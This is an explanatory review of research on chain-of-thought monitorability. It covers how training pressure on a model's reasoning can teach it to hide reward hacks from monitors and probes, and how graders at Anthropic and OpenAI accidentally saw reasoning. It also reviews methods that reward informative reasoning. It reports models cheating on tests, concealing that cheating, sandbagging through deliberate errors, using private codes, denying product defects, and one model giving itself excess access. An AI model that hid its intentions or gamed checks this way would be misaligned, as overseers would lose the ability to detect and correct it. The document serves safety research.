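Warnings against training on reasoning usually concern "strong" pressure, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Wong and colleagues propose monitor reward dominance, which is the size of the monitor's penalty divided by the size of the rest of the reward, averaged over the first 20 steps of training, before hacking takes hold. An attempt that earns 1.5 points and loses 0.3 to the monitor would contribute 0.2 to the average.

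They varied this figure by changing the size of the penalty, the monitor's sensitivity and the way its score affected the reward. Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking, and the model had no need to evade the monitor because hacking was still worthwhile despite the penalties. Greater dominance was associated with less hacking (a correlation of −0.65). With activation probes, however, it was also associated with larger changes in the model's activations that hid hacks from the probe, although that relationship was weak (−0.24 on a scale where more negative numbers mean more evasion). In the harshest setting, with a penalty worth twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs broke down and the models gave only wrong answers. That resembles the point in the worked example at which failing quietly earns a higher reward than an honest attempt.

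A developer has to make a penalty large enough to affect behaviour, but one that large can also teach evasion. Wong and colleagues could not find a safe range for monitors that read text, because the dominance of their language-model judges varied too little, from 0 to 0.15.

The effect of a penalty depends on what it targets as well as its size. A penalty on length doesn't single out incriminating sentences, but it might still teach a model to skip important steps. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason more briefly. They found that this mostly preserved monitorability, but could reduce it when the training compressed the reasoning very heavily.

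Even very weak pressure on the reasoning might add up over a long training run. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written after OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had seen chains of thought by mistake, considers this possibility. The review assumes, as a rough rule, that weak pressure on many attempts has about the same effect as full pressure on proportionally fewer. If the reasoning influences the reward only one ten-thousandth as much as everything else combined, training on a billion attempts would change the reasoning about as much as 100,000 attempts in which only the reasoning counted.

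For GPT-5.4 Thinking, Redwood Research supposes that training involved ten trillion tokens, that 1.5% of attempts went to a grader that could see the reasoning, and that seeing it changed at most 1% of those grades. That gives up to 1.5 billion affected tokens, though the size of the run is a guess and the true figure could be zero. Redwood Research still thinks the number of affected tokens could plausibly exceed the amount of reinforcement learning in almost any study of how quickly training damages monitorability.

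OpenAI ran experiments with more affected samples than its released models had received, and in several of them the properties it measured didn't change. This is some evidence that small amounts of this training are harmless. Redwood Research cautions that different properties of the reasoning may change at different speeds. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Its scores on tests for ordinary reward hacking or flattery would not change, because those tests measure other behaviour.

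Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers did not yet have a good understanding of what kinds and amounts of pressure make a chain of thought significantly harder to monitor. Later experiments have identified penalties that are clearly too strong for small models, but have not established a safe level for frontier models.

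## Can reasoning become less revealing when nobody means to train it?

A chain of thought can become less revealing even if the developer decides never to grade it. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, and developers train the answer to be polite, brief and safe as well as correct. Some of that training can carry over to the reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have also graded reasoning by mistake and found out only afterwards.

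### Grading only the answer

In the shipping example, a developer might add a reviewer who reads only the agent's final message and takes away a point if the message admits to changing the test file. The reward still depends only on the problem and the output, so this counts as outcome-based training. But the model writes its message after its reasoning, and partly on the basis of it. The average reward that follows a chain of thought *c* is

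*V(x, c) = Σ P(a | x, c) × R(x, a)*

where *P(a | x, c)* is the probability that the model produces output *a* after writing *c*, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. Suppose the model always cheats and always passes the tests, which earns 1 point. If its reasoning states the plan, the message admits to it 60% of the time, and the average reward is 0.4. If the reasoning leaves the plan out, the message admits to it 10% of the time, and the average is 0.9. Training will favour the reasoning that leaves the plan out, although nobody graded it.

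Researchers call this conditional spillover. Another kind, parametric spillover, can happen even if the output doesn't depend on the reasoning. The same parameters produce both the reasoning and the output, so an adjustment that makes an admission less likely in a message can make the same words less likely in the chain of thought.

In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), Luke Marks, Jacob Drori and colleagues trained language models in toy environments and penalised some property of the output. The penalty also suppressed that property in the chain of thought, even when it was relevant to completing the task. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the reward hack was easy and probably needed little or no reasoning. He added that, because there was only one task, the model could also have learned a narrow rule for it.

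Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, whose 2026 results Zhou and Tao cite, tested whether the effect carries over to new tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four kinds of multiple-choice question, each with leaked information that pointed to a particular answer. For example, some questions came with incorrect scores from a grader, and others with the user's own opinion. They instructed the model to ignore the leak but rewarded answers that followed it. After reasoning, the model wrote a summary for the user, and another language model penalised summaries that revealed use of the leak. In separate runs, the penalty applied to the reasoning instead.

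Each run trained on three of the four tasks, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and kept the fourth for testing. Penalising only the summaries made models follow leaks without mentioning them in their reasoning, including on the held-out tasks. In another test, users held dangerous medical beliefs. In one example, the model wrote as though it were unsure about basic first aid for burns, then agreed with the user that essential oils were the right treatment.

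The published graphs show the clearest cases from four training runs, so they are a poor guide to how often this would happen. The penalty on summaries was also stricter than the one on reasoning, which makes the two hard to compare. Finally, following a leak takes hardly any reasoning, so the models could stop being open about it and still do the task. The experiments don't show whether grading the output could also lead a model to hide a plan that it has to write down.

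### When thinking and output run together

An agent that works for hours alternates between thinking and acting. It thinks, runs a command, reads the result, leaves a note in a file, thinks again and sends a message to a colleague. Developers have to supervise the commands and messages because those can do harm.

The agent repairing the shipping program might leave a comment in the code such as "can't work out the rounding, so I've typed in the expected price". A reviewer will reasonably mark that down as bad work, but the comment also candidly reveals the agent's reasoning. The agent may learn to omit such comments, and then to omit the same thoughts from its chain of thought.

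Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, guesses that this kind of overlap is a large part of why Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He thinks Anthropic's models don't strongly distinguish the space for thinking from the output, and sometimes do their thinking in the output, where graders see it. He expects the resulting training pressure mostly to make models stop writing down thoughts they didn't need to write down, rather than make them better at doing hard reasoning silently.

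### Shorter reasoning, and reasoning with an audience

A length penalty reduces the reward equally for every token, but some tokens contribute more to earning it than others. Suppose the penalty is 0.0005 points per token and passing earns 1 point. A 20-token sentence announcing a plan to change the test file reduces the reward by 0.01, and the model gets the same result without it. A 400-token calculation reduces the reward by 0.2, but adds 0.4 on average if it raises the chance of passing from 50% to 90%. Training will therefore tend to keep the calculation and remove the announcement, which would have been much more useful to a monitor.

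*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists three ways its test models had become less monitorable: training against a monitor, training on synthetic documents, and compression of the reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that shortening the reasoning mostly did no harm unless the compression was very heavy, so the size of the penalty per token probably matters a good deal.

Reasoning can also become less revealing because people read it. Someone who asks for comments on a business plan might get a tactful reply but give it one star after seeing "this plan is hopeless" in the reasoning. A company that trains on such ratings is training the reasoning too, even if it never meant to. Skaf and colleagues note that customers' preferences or regulation could also give developers a reason to train away reasoning that looks harmful. OpenAI reduced this pressure by hiding the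 raw reasoning from users, but that also makes it harder for outside researchers to study.

### Patching what the monitor finds

Developers often use monitors during training to find flaws in the tasks, which they can then fix. In the training run OpenAI described in 2025, the agent discovered two reward hacks that worked in nearly every environment, and each caused a large spike in the hacks the monitor detected. Closing such a loophole removes the reward for the cheat, however the model describes it, so it is much safer than penalising the description.

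Patching still favours cheating that the monitor misses. Imagine a set of training tasks with 100 flaws, all equally easy to exploit. The model exploits 60 of them openly and 40 without mentioning it, and the developer patches the 60 that the monitor finds. Cheating falls by 60%, but the monitor's detection rate falls from 60% to zero, even though the model writes as it did before. If training continues, the only cheating that earns a reward is the kind the model doesn't mention, and it may start to reason that way elsewhere. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the hacks developers observe could push a model towards hacks that are more likely to go undetected.

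Reasoning can also become less revealing when a developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that sets off the fewest alarms. That version may behave best, or its misbehavior may just be harder for the monitor to detect. In Zhou and Tao's three runs against their simpler monitor, this rule would have picked the run with the most cheating. Still, this selection exerts much less pressure than a penalty during training, because a choice among eight versions provides at most three bits of information about what the monitor flags, while a penalty gives feedback on every attempt.

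In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an attempt to limit this selection. The company doesn't train directly on the results of its training monitors, alignment audits or monitoring of live use. When one of these reveals a subtle problem, staff look for the cause and build a small, separate test that reproduces the problem. They then try fixes against that test, using training data from a third source.

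Early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems such as the model giving itself more access than it should have had. Anthropic added training tasks that rewarded the model only for avoiding such behaviour, not for finishing the job, so it had nothing to gain from doing the same thing more discreetly.

Anthropic also tested how well its training monitor could detect reward hacks that were deliberately disguised. It had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough for it to rate as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic regards the second test as unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against the monitor.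 But a training run provides far more feedback than 50 edits, so a developer who did train against such a monitor could expect it to become much less useful.

### When ordinary training makes reasoning clearer

Reinforcement learning doesn't always wear monitorability away. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights, and rewarded them only for correct answers in the right format. They tracked g-mean² as training went on, mostly by planting hints in questions and having a larger model read the reasoning. Monitorability usually rose quickly and then levelled off or slipped back slightly. How much it rose depended on the training data:

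| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

These are averages over the two models on part of the test suite. They probably exaggerate the early gains, because they compare the starting model with the best version from the first 300 steps, and chance variation between versions would make that difference positive even if nothing had improved. Science training also made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on programming and sandbagging tests.

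Instruction-following exercises, which require a model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped even when they came late. Qwen3-4B's peak score was 0.542 when it trained on the other three subjects, and 0.639 when it trained on those subjects for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600. The smaller model's peak rose from 0.420 to 0.566. Getting better at a task didn't reliably make a model easier to monitor, and in some subjects performance and monitorability moved in opposite directions.

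The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The smaller model's average score was 0.39 after training on mathematics problems it could initially solve at least half the time, and 0.21 after training on harder ones. After the harder training, it scored 0.06 on mathematics questions. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model solved the harder problems too rarely for training to produce a consistent way of reasoning.

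Raising the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29. In OpenAI's tests, by contrast, models that reasoned for longer in use were generally easier to monitor. Both results can hold, because more thinking on a given problem gives a monitor more to read, while Xiong and colleagues suggest that training with a loose limit encourages rambling or repetitive reasoning. A cap on length also differs from a penalty on every token because it doesn't discourage short admissions.

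The gains in monitorability may not mean that the models relied more on what they wrote. As monitorability rose, their responses usually became less varied, and both the reasoning and the answers drew more on the prompt. Scores tended to be lower when answers drew more heavily on the reasoning. The planted hints were in the prompt, so a model that attends more closely to the prompt may mention them more often even if its reasoning has no more influence on its answer. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, this test agreed with the hint-based scores on most tasks, but it agreed less consistently for the smaller model.

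These runs rewarded the models for right answers and did not penalize them for mentioning a hint, so concealment earned no reward. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the checkers had loopholes, and some models wrote misleading reasoning even when the reward did not include a monitor. Outcome-based training seems most likely to help when the reward measures the real task and the model can do that task. It is hard to guarantee both conditions on the work where developers most need monitoring.

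### The accidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview also disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). The error affected computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The reward code sometimes included preference models, which score responses in place of people. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had also selected some training examples from earlier models' transcripts using filters with access to the reasoning.

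Redwood Research counts two earlier incidents. Graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate technical error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. According to a news item on Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that reasoning had also leaked into reward calculations for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in an estimated 2.7% of episodes. Anthropic called this a lower bound and said it aimed to bring the share below 0.1% with new controls.

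In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one partly reassuring test, the model solved mathematics problems just as well when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't storing information in its exact choice of words. But a paraphrase test can't detect thoughts the model left out, and a grader that penalizes certain thoughts would most likely lead the model to leave them out.

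Redwood Research noted that Anthropic did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring to argue that the model was safe, and so had not made protecting it a top priority. By August, more seemed to depend on it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the first claim in Anthropic's new report is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, based partly on tests in which they do badly at keeping things out of their reasoning. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz says the reasoning has faced grading pressure "quite a lot".

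The largest error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. The error exposed 8% of episodes, so about eight of those examples would have been affected, and the chance of seeing none was roughly one in 4,000. The earlier error exposed under 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of the same size would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected example.

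An automated test could look for rarer errors by altering the chain of thought in a randomly chosen attempt, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood Research estimates that one person could have noticed the larger error in a few hours and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks.

### The accident at OpenAI

In the same article, Redwood Research congratulated OpenAI on apparently having kept its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake. It had built a system to automatically detect training on chains of thought, scanned its past runs, and found that some language-model graders had seen the reasoning. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts.

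OpenAI first checked whether seeing the reasoning had changed the grades. Graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders that couldn't read it agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, and the score again showed no effect, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded from these results and its experiments on deliberate grading that the accident was unlikely to have done substantial damage.

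Redwood Research, which saw an early draft of OpenAI's account, mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. He estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

Part of that remaining doubt comes from the comparison between graders. If two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree on 3% of attempts because of small differences in their prompts, the test can't detect whether seeing the reasoning changes another 1%. The review suggests measuring the average difference between rewards given with and without the reasoning, relative to how much rewards vary overall.

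Comparing average scores would reveal a small general bias but could still miss a rare one. If 100,000 attempts are scored from 0 to 1, and the difference between two graders' scores varies by about 0.3 from one attempt to the next, chance would typically move the average difference by about 0.001. A grader that took a full point from 1% of attempts because of their reasoning would shift the average by 0.01, which would stand out. A grader that did so for one attempt in 1,000, whenever the model mentioned a wish for power, would shift it by only 0.001, about as much as chance would. OpenAI could look for those attempts directly only if it knew what kind of sentence to search for.

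Monitorability scores could miss such a change too, but Redwood Research doubts that a model that had only stopped mentioning its goals would be much harder to catch misbehaving. If it tried to sabotage a program, its chain of thought would probably still reveal the attempt. But developers might lose the earlier warning that the model had such goals, and the chance to investigate before it acted on them.

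How reassuring the evidence is also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company added answers to Redwood Research's most important questions before publishing, but it didn't share the evidence behind some of its statements or the scale of its reinforcement learning, which is commercially sensitive. The reviewer found the conclusions reasonable if he gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but he would not have found them convincing if he had assumed it was reporting selectively.

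### How much a small leak matters

The share of attempts exposed is a poor measure of the pressure on the reasoning. A program that receives the chain of thought but checks only whether a spreadsheet cell contains the right number puts no pressure on the reasoning, even if 8% of training is exposed, whereas a preference model that gives alarming sentences lower scores discourages them whenever they appear. Anthropic's larger percentage therefore needn't mean more damage than OpenAI's 1.5%. Timing may also matter. Redwood Research thinks even the tiny exposure near the end of Opus 4.6's training could plausibly have affected its behaviour.

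The evidence makes a broad loss of monitorability unlikely for OpenAI's models. The case against such a loss is weaker for Anthropic's models, since the company itself was unsure what effect the error had. Neither investigation can rule out that a model stopped mentioning something it had rarely mentioned before. The best evidence would come from comparing the model with a version trained without the error, but researchers would still have to notice that a rare kind of sentence in one set of transcripts was missing from the other.

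Fixing the code doesn't necessarily undo the effect, because companies train new models partly on text from old ones. A model that learned to leave something out of its reasoning can pass the habit on through its transcripts, even if nobody grades the new model's reasoning. The November 2026 study that Pachocki co-wrote also found that training on model-generated data can give models more control over their chains of thought. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this inheritance, and spillover from graded outputs, affect monitorability more than OpenAI's accident did. It therefore advises company staff and outside campaigners not to focus too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning.

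## Can reasoning be trained without teaching concealment?

OpenAI's paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) called process supervision, which grades a model's reasoning, "inherently safer" than grading outcomes because it directly rewards reasoning that people approve of. But by March 2025, the company was warning developers against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz turned this warning into an absolute rule that developers should train only on a model's outputs, never on the technique used to detect its misbehavior.

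A flat rule against training on reasoning traces saves developers from judging how much training pressure is too much. But it also forbids rewards that might make reasoning more revealing, and several groups had some success with such rewards in 2026.

### The argument for limited supervision

Korbak and colleagues find it "plausible, though far from clear" that some process supervision could substantially improve alignment by changing how a model reasons. They add that it could help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They warn that research aimed at preserving today's chains of thought unconditionally might miss such methods.

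Training on reasoning is attractive because outcome-based training can't distinguish between models that do the right thing for different reasons. Suppose two models both leave the shipping program's test file alone, one because the user needs correct prices and the other because it expects somebody to check. They earn the same reward, but they may behave differently when nobody is checking. A reward that depends on the reasoning could favour the first model, provided the reasoning is honest.

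*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on an AI safety forum, makes the most direct case for trying this. It tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on proxies for good behaviour, including the verdicts of chain-of-thought monitors. It accepts that such training partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour, so the argument depends on how much misbehaviour it removes and how much it hides.

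Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 attempts and a monitor catches 90 of them. The developer trains against the monitor, and the model now misbehaves in only 20 of 10,000 attempts. If the monitor still catches 80% of those, four go undetected instead of ten. If it catches 50%, ten go undetected, as before. If it catches 10%, 18 go undetected, which is worse than before the training, even though the number of alarms has fallen from 90 to two.

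*CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's paper on its 2025 experiment, offers some support for mild training. Adding a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents under low optimisation pressure, but the agents learned to hide their intentions when the pressure became too great. Stopping early might keep the benefit, although the paper notes that it is hard to tell when reasoning has become obfuscated.

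It also matters which faults developers train against. They will be most tempted to train away everyday faults such as rambling or careless shortcuts, because these are common and annoy customers. That could remove the evidence they need to spot rarer, more serious misbehaviour. If a monitor detects a model plotting against its developers, withdrawing the model seems much better than penalising the plotting until it no longer shows in its reasoning.

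The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, where appropriate, not to train chains of thought "for purposes other than producing better outputs and actions". This leaves unclear whether developers may penalise plans to cheat that appear in the chain of thought, because a developer who does so is trying to produce better actions.

### When the rewards conflict

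Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, propose a way to predict which rewards will cause trouble. They divide the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output and shapes the model's computation, and a CoT reward, which depends only on the reasoning text and shapes the words the model writes there. They predict trouble when the model cannot earn both rewards while describing its computation truthfully.

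The rewards are in conflict if reasoning that scores well can't describe the computation that earns the output reward. In the shipping example, the model earns the output reward by changing the test file, and a monitor deducts points if the reasoning mentions the change. To pass the tests this way without losing points, the model must leave the change out of its reasoning, so Kaufmann and colleagues predict that monitorability will fall.

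The rewards are orthogonal if some truthful text can earn both. The paper gives the example of a reward for writing in capital letters. It predicts that this reward will have no effect on monitoring, because a model can still write "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS" and a monitor can still read it.

The rewards for a model's reasoning and its output are aligned if writing reasoning that scores well makes the model do computations that also improve the output. A grader that rewards valid steps in a price calculation would fit, since a model that works through the right steps is more likely to reach the right price. Monitorability is predicted to improve in this case.

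They tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, a model had to follow a series of coin flips and report the final state. A length penalty conflicted with the task and pushed the model to use abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was tracking. In the other, the model planted a backdoor in code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. Monitorability fell sharply under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones.

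Models also had much more trouble learning conflicting rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to reason openly, which only strong pressure can overcome. That could explain why models in some earlier experiments didn't hide their reasoning even though they had an incentive to.

The classification is useful to a developer who knows how a model can earn the output reward. If the model can pass by changing the test file, a penalty for talking about changing it conflicts with the output reward. If the developer has locked the file, only a real repair can pass, and the same penalty creates no conflict. The developer has to know about the loophole to classify the reward correctly, and a developer who knows about it can close it, so the danger is greatest with loopholes that nobody has found.

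Many tasks will fall between the categories. If a model can repair the program honestly 60% of the time, truthful reasoning can earn both rewards on some attempts but not others. Whether training favors concealment then depends on the size of the penalty and how often the monitor catches disguised cheating.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

A different approach is to reward reasoning for helping a reader predict what the model will do. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an answer or action *a*, a chain of thought *c* and a problem *x*, it is

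*I(A; C | X) = average of log [P(a | x, c) / P(a | x)]*

The fraction is the probability of the output given the reasoning, divided by its probability given only the problem. Anwar and colleagues estimate the denominator by averaging the probability of the output after each chain of thought from 16 attempts at the same problem.

For example, in one attempt from a smaller group of four, the model writes that it will change the test file and then does so. The probability of that change might be 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from the other attempts. The average is 0.3, so the attempt scores log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the model had written something vague, and the change had a probability of 0.3 after any of the four pieces of reasoning, the score would be log(1), or zero. The real method also divides the score by the length of the output and caps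 the reward. This part of the reward doesn't depend on anyone labeling the attempt as cheating or on a monitor's judgment.

Anwar and colleagues also proved that reading the reasoning can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × *I(Y; C | X)*), where *Y* is the property the monitor looks for, such as cheating. With 0.02 units of information about cheating, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. But the training reward measures information about the whole output, some of which may be irrelevant. For example, reasoning could predict every variable name in a program without helping anyone tell whether the program cheats.

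The new reward was added to the three experiments in which models had learned to satisfy both a flawed checker and a monitor, and the pressure to satisfy the monitor remained.

| Task | Cheating, without and with the new reward | Genuine success | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming | 72.0% → 11.9% | 25.4% → 71.2% | 28.5% → 88.9% |
| Mathematics | 96.9% → 1.3% | 1.4% → 19.0% | 6.4% → 94.3% |
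| Lean translation | 98.4% → 25.8% | 0.6% → 23.3% | 0.8% → 51.2% |

The fall in cheating is impressive, but the accuracy figures don't establish that the monitor caught the cheating that remained. On the task where only 11.9% of programs cheated, a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 88.1% of the time, almost as often as the real one. On the other two tasks, it would have been right 98.7% and 74.2% of the time, more often than the real monitor.

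The new reward probably reduced cheating so much, despite not testing for it, because the cheats were repetitive. A model that copies two expected answers into its program will write much the same program whatever its reasoning, so the reasoning can't carry much information about the output. On the programming task, the estimated information was 0.002 for a model trained only on the flawed checker and 0.015 for one rewarded for real solutions. On Lean translation, where the new reward left the most cheating, the estimate was 0.019 for both. A cheat that required a new plan each time might score quite well on this reward.

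### Ways around an informative reward

A model could try to earn this reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. When they told it that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. However, another model classified only about 1% of attempts as deliberate gaming, even when the prompt explained how to exploit the formula. In the Lean experiment, over half the chains of thought contained the complete final answer, often as a draft. Deleting the copied text hardly changed the monitor's accuracy.

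Private codes are a harder problem because the information reward uses the model's own probabilities to measure how informative its reasoning is, so a code that only the model can read counts as informative. Anwar and colleagues looked for such codes in the equation-solving experiment, where a model earned reward for a right answer and for making the monitor expect a wrong one. They added the information reward and trained a three-billion-parameter model five times. In one run, the model stopped misleading the monitor and showed its working. In three, it still misled the monitor some of the time, for instance by writing mistakes that it ignored when answering. In the last run, it wrote reasoning that the monitor couldn't decode. That run had by far the highest information score, but the model became much worse at solving equations.

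Kaufmann and colleagues' classification helps explain the difference between the programming and equation tasks. In the programming task, a model can satisfy the checker, the monitor and the information reward together by writing a real program and explaining it truthfully. In the equation task, truthful reasoning leads the monitor to expect the right answer, so the model has to give up some reward or find a private code. Anwar and colleagues suggest calculating the information with another model's probabilities, which would make such a code worthless, but they expect this version to be harder to estimate and train.

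A model can reason in plain English and earn the reward without revealing its motive. Suppose a model wants to fail a test that asks for 17 × 24. It writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 58, and answers 398. The deliberate error predicts the wrong answer as well as an admission of sandbagging would, so this reward gives the model no reason to prefer the admission. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies when a monitor looks for a property of the model itself, such as whether it knows about its situation. Their method is better suited to showing what a model is about to do than why it would do it.

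### Repairing a model that has learned to conceal

Bakker and Anwar tried to undo concealment after a model had learned it. They added a separate training stage that rewarded only informative reasoning, with no reward for completing the task and no feedback from a monitor.

The new version changes the earlier method in two ways. First, it concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. Within each group of attempts, everything above the 75th percentile for informativeness gets the same reward, so the model gains nothing by making its clearest reasoning even clearer. Second, it limits how much the outputs that follow a given chain of thought can change, which discourages the model from giving old words private meanings. For example, if "check the rounding" used to lead to a rounding fix, the model is penalized when the same words start leading to something else.

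They started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had been trained with Anwar and colleagues' method to cheat on programming tasks and fool a monitor. Recall is the share of the remaining cheats that the monitor caught.

| Training | Cheating | Honest passes | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (concealing model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
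| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| No focus on the least informative | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

In 1,000 attempts, roughly 850 cheats would have escaped the monitor before the repair and 170 after it. Most of the improvement came from less cheating, since the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheats that remained. The model trained only to write more reached almost the same average length as the model trained with the full method, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats, so length can't explain much of the gain. The model trained without the limit on changed outputs cheated least, but more than two thirds of its programs were neither cheats nor working solutions.

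Bakker and Anwar distinguish two ways a model can become easier to monitor: revelation, where it does the same thing as before but says so, and replacement, where it switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. They separated the effects by combining the reasoning from one version of the model with the code-writing of another. Honest passes rose mainly because the model reasoned differently, and the concealing model could already have turned that new reasoning into correct code. The way the model wrote code from a given piece of reasoning hardly changed. It had apparently kept the ability to cheat but become less likely to try it, so more training on the same flawed checker might bring the cheating back. Bakker and Anwar say further work must establish whether the gains survive continued training.

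The researchers got a better detection rate with GPT-OSS-120B. They first trained it on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers, and on others describing a monitor that would have it shut down if it reasoned about hiding them. The model learned to hide its reasoning even though the training never penalized its chain of thought. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After the repair, the model denied defects 24.5% of the time, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

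The method also restored some of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B had lost when Bakker and Anwar trained it to reason more briefly. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

### Rewarding disclosure

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, rewarded models more directly for disclosing what had influenced them. They built pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. The second prompt in each pair might add a medical finding, suggest an answer, put pressure on the model to fail a test, or give it an incentive to deceive someone.

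They used these prompts in three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model received private instructions to explain how the addition affected it, and the model learned to imitate the resulting reasoning without seeing the instructions. In on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote its own reasoning, and a copy with the private instructions indicated at each token what the copy would have been more likely to write. In reinforcement learning, one judge checked whether the answer was the one the addition favoured, and another checked whether the reasoning cited the addition and committed to that answer. The model earned 4 points if it passed both checks, lost 2 if it passed only one, and got 0 if it passed neither.

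This reverses the usual incentive to conceal. A model that gives in to the pressure does better by admitting it, because it loses 6 points by staying silent. But a model that resists the pressure and answers honestly scores 0, which is 4 points less than it would get for deceiving someone and saying so in its reasoning. A developer who used this reward alone could end up with a model that misbehaves more often, though openly. The developer would need to combine the reward with one for honest answers, which could bring back some of the incentive to conceal. The method also needs a judge that can recognise the deceptive or deliberately wrong answer without seeing the reasoning, which is hard to provide for work nobody can check.

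Fu and colleagues measured the results more strictly than most earlier studies had. OpenAI's intervention tests estimate the highest detection rate that fits the evidence, and Fu and colleagues also estimated the lowest. In the earlier example, a hint caused about 18 of 24 answers, and the monitor flagged 9 of the 24. The hint might have caused all 9, but the model might have given up to 6 of them anyway. The monitor therefore caught between 3 and 9 of the answers the hint caused, or 17% to 50%.

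They trained three models with each method and tested each trained model with three monitors, making 27 combinations. Their monitorability score rose in all 27 using the higher estimate and in 26 using the lower one. The gains varied widely. For Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion weights, reinforcement learning raised the higher estimate from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100 with one monitor. One combination with Qwen3.5-9B gained 0.01 points. Scores on some individual tasks fell considerably.

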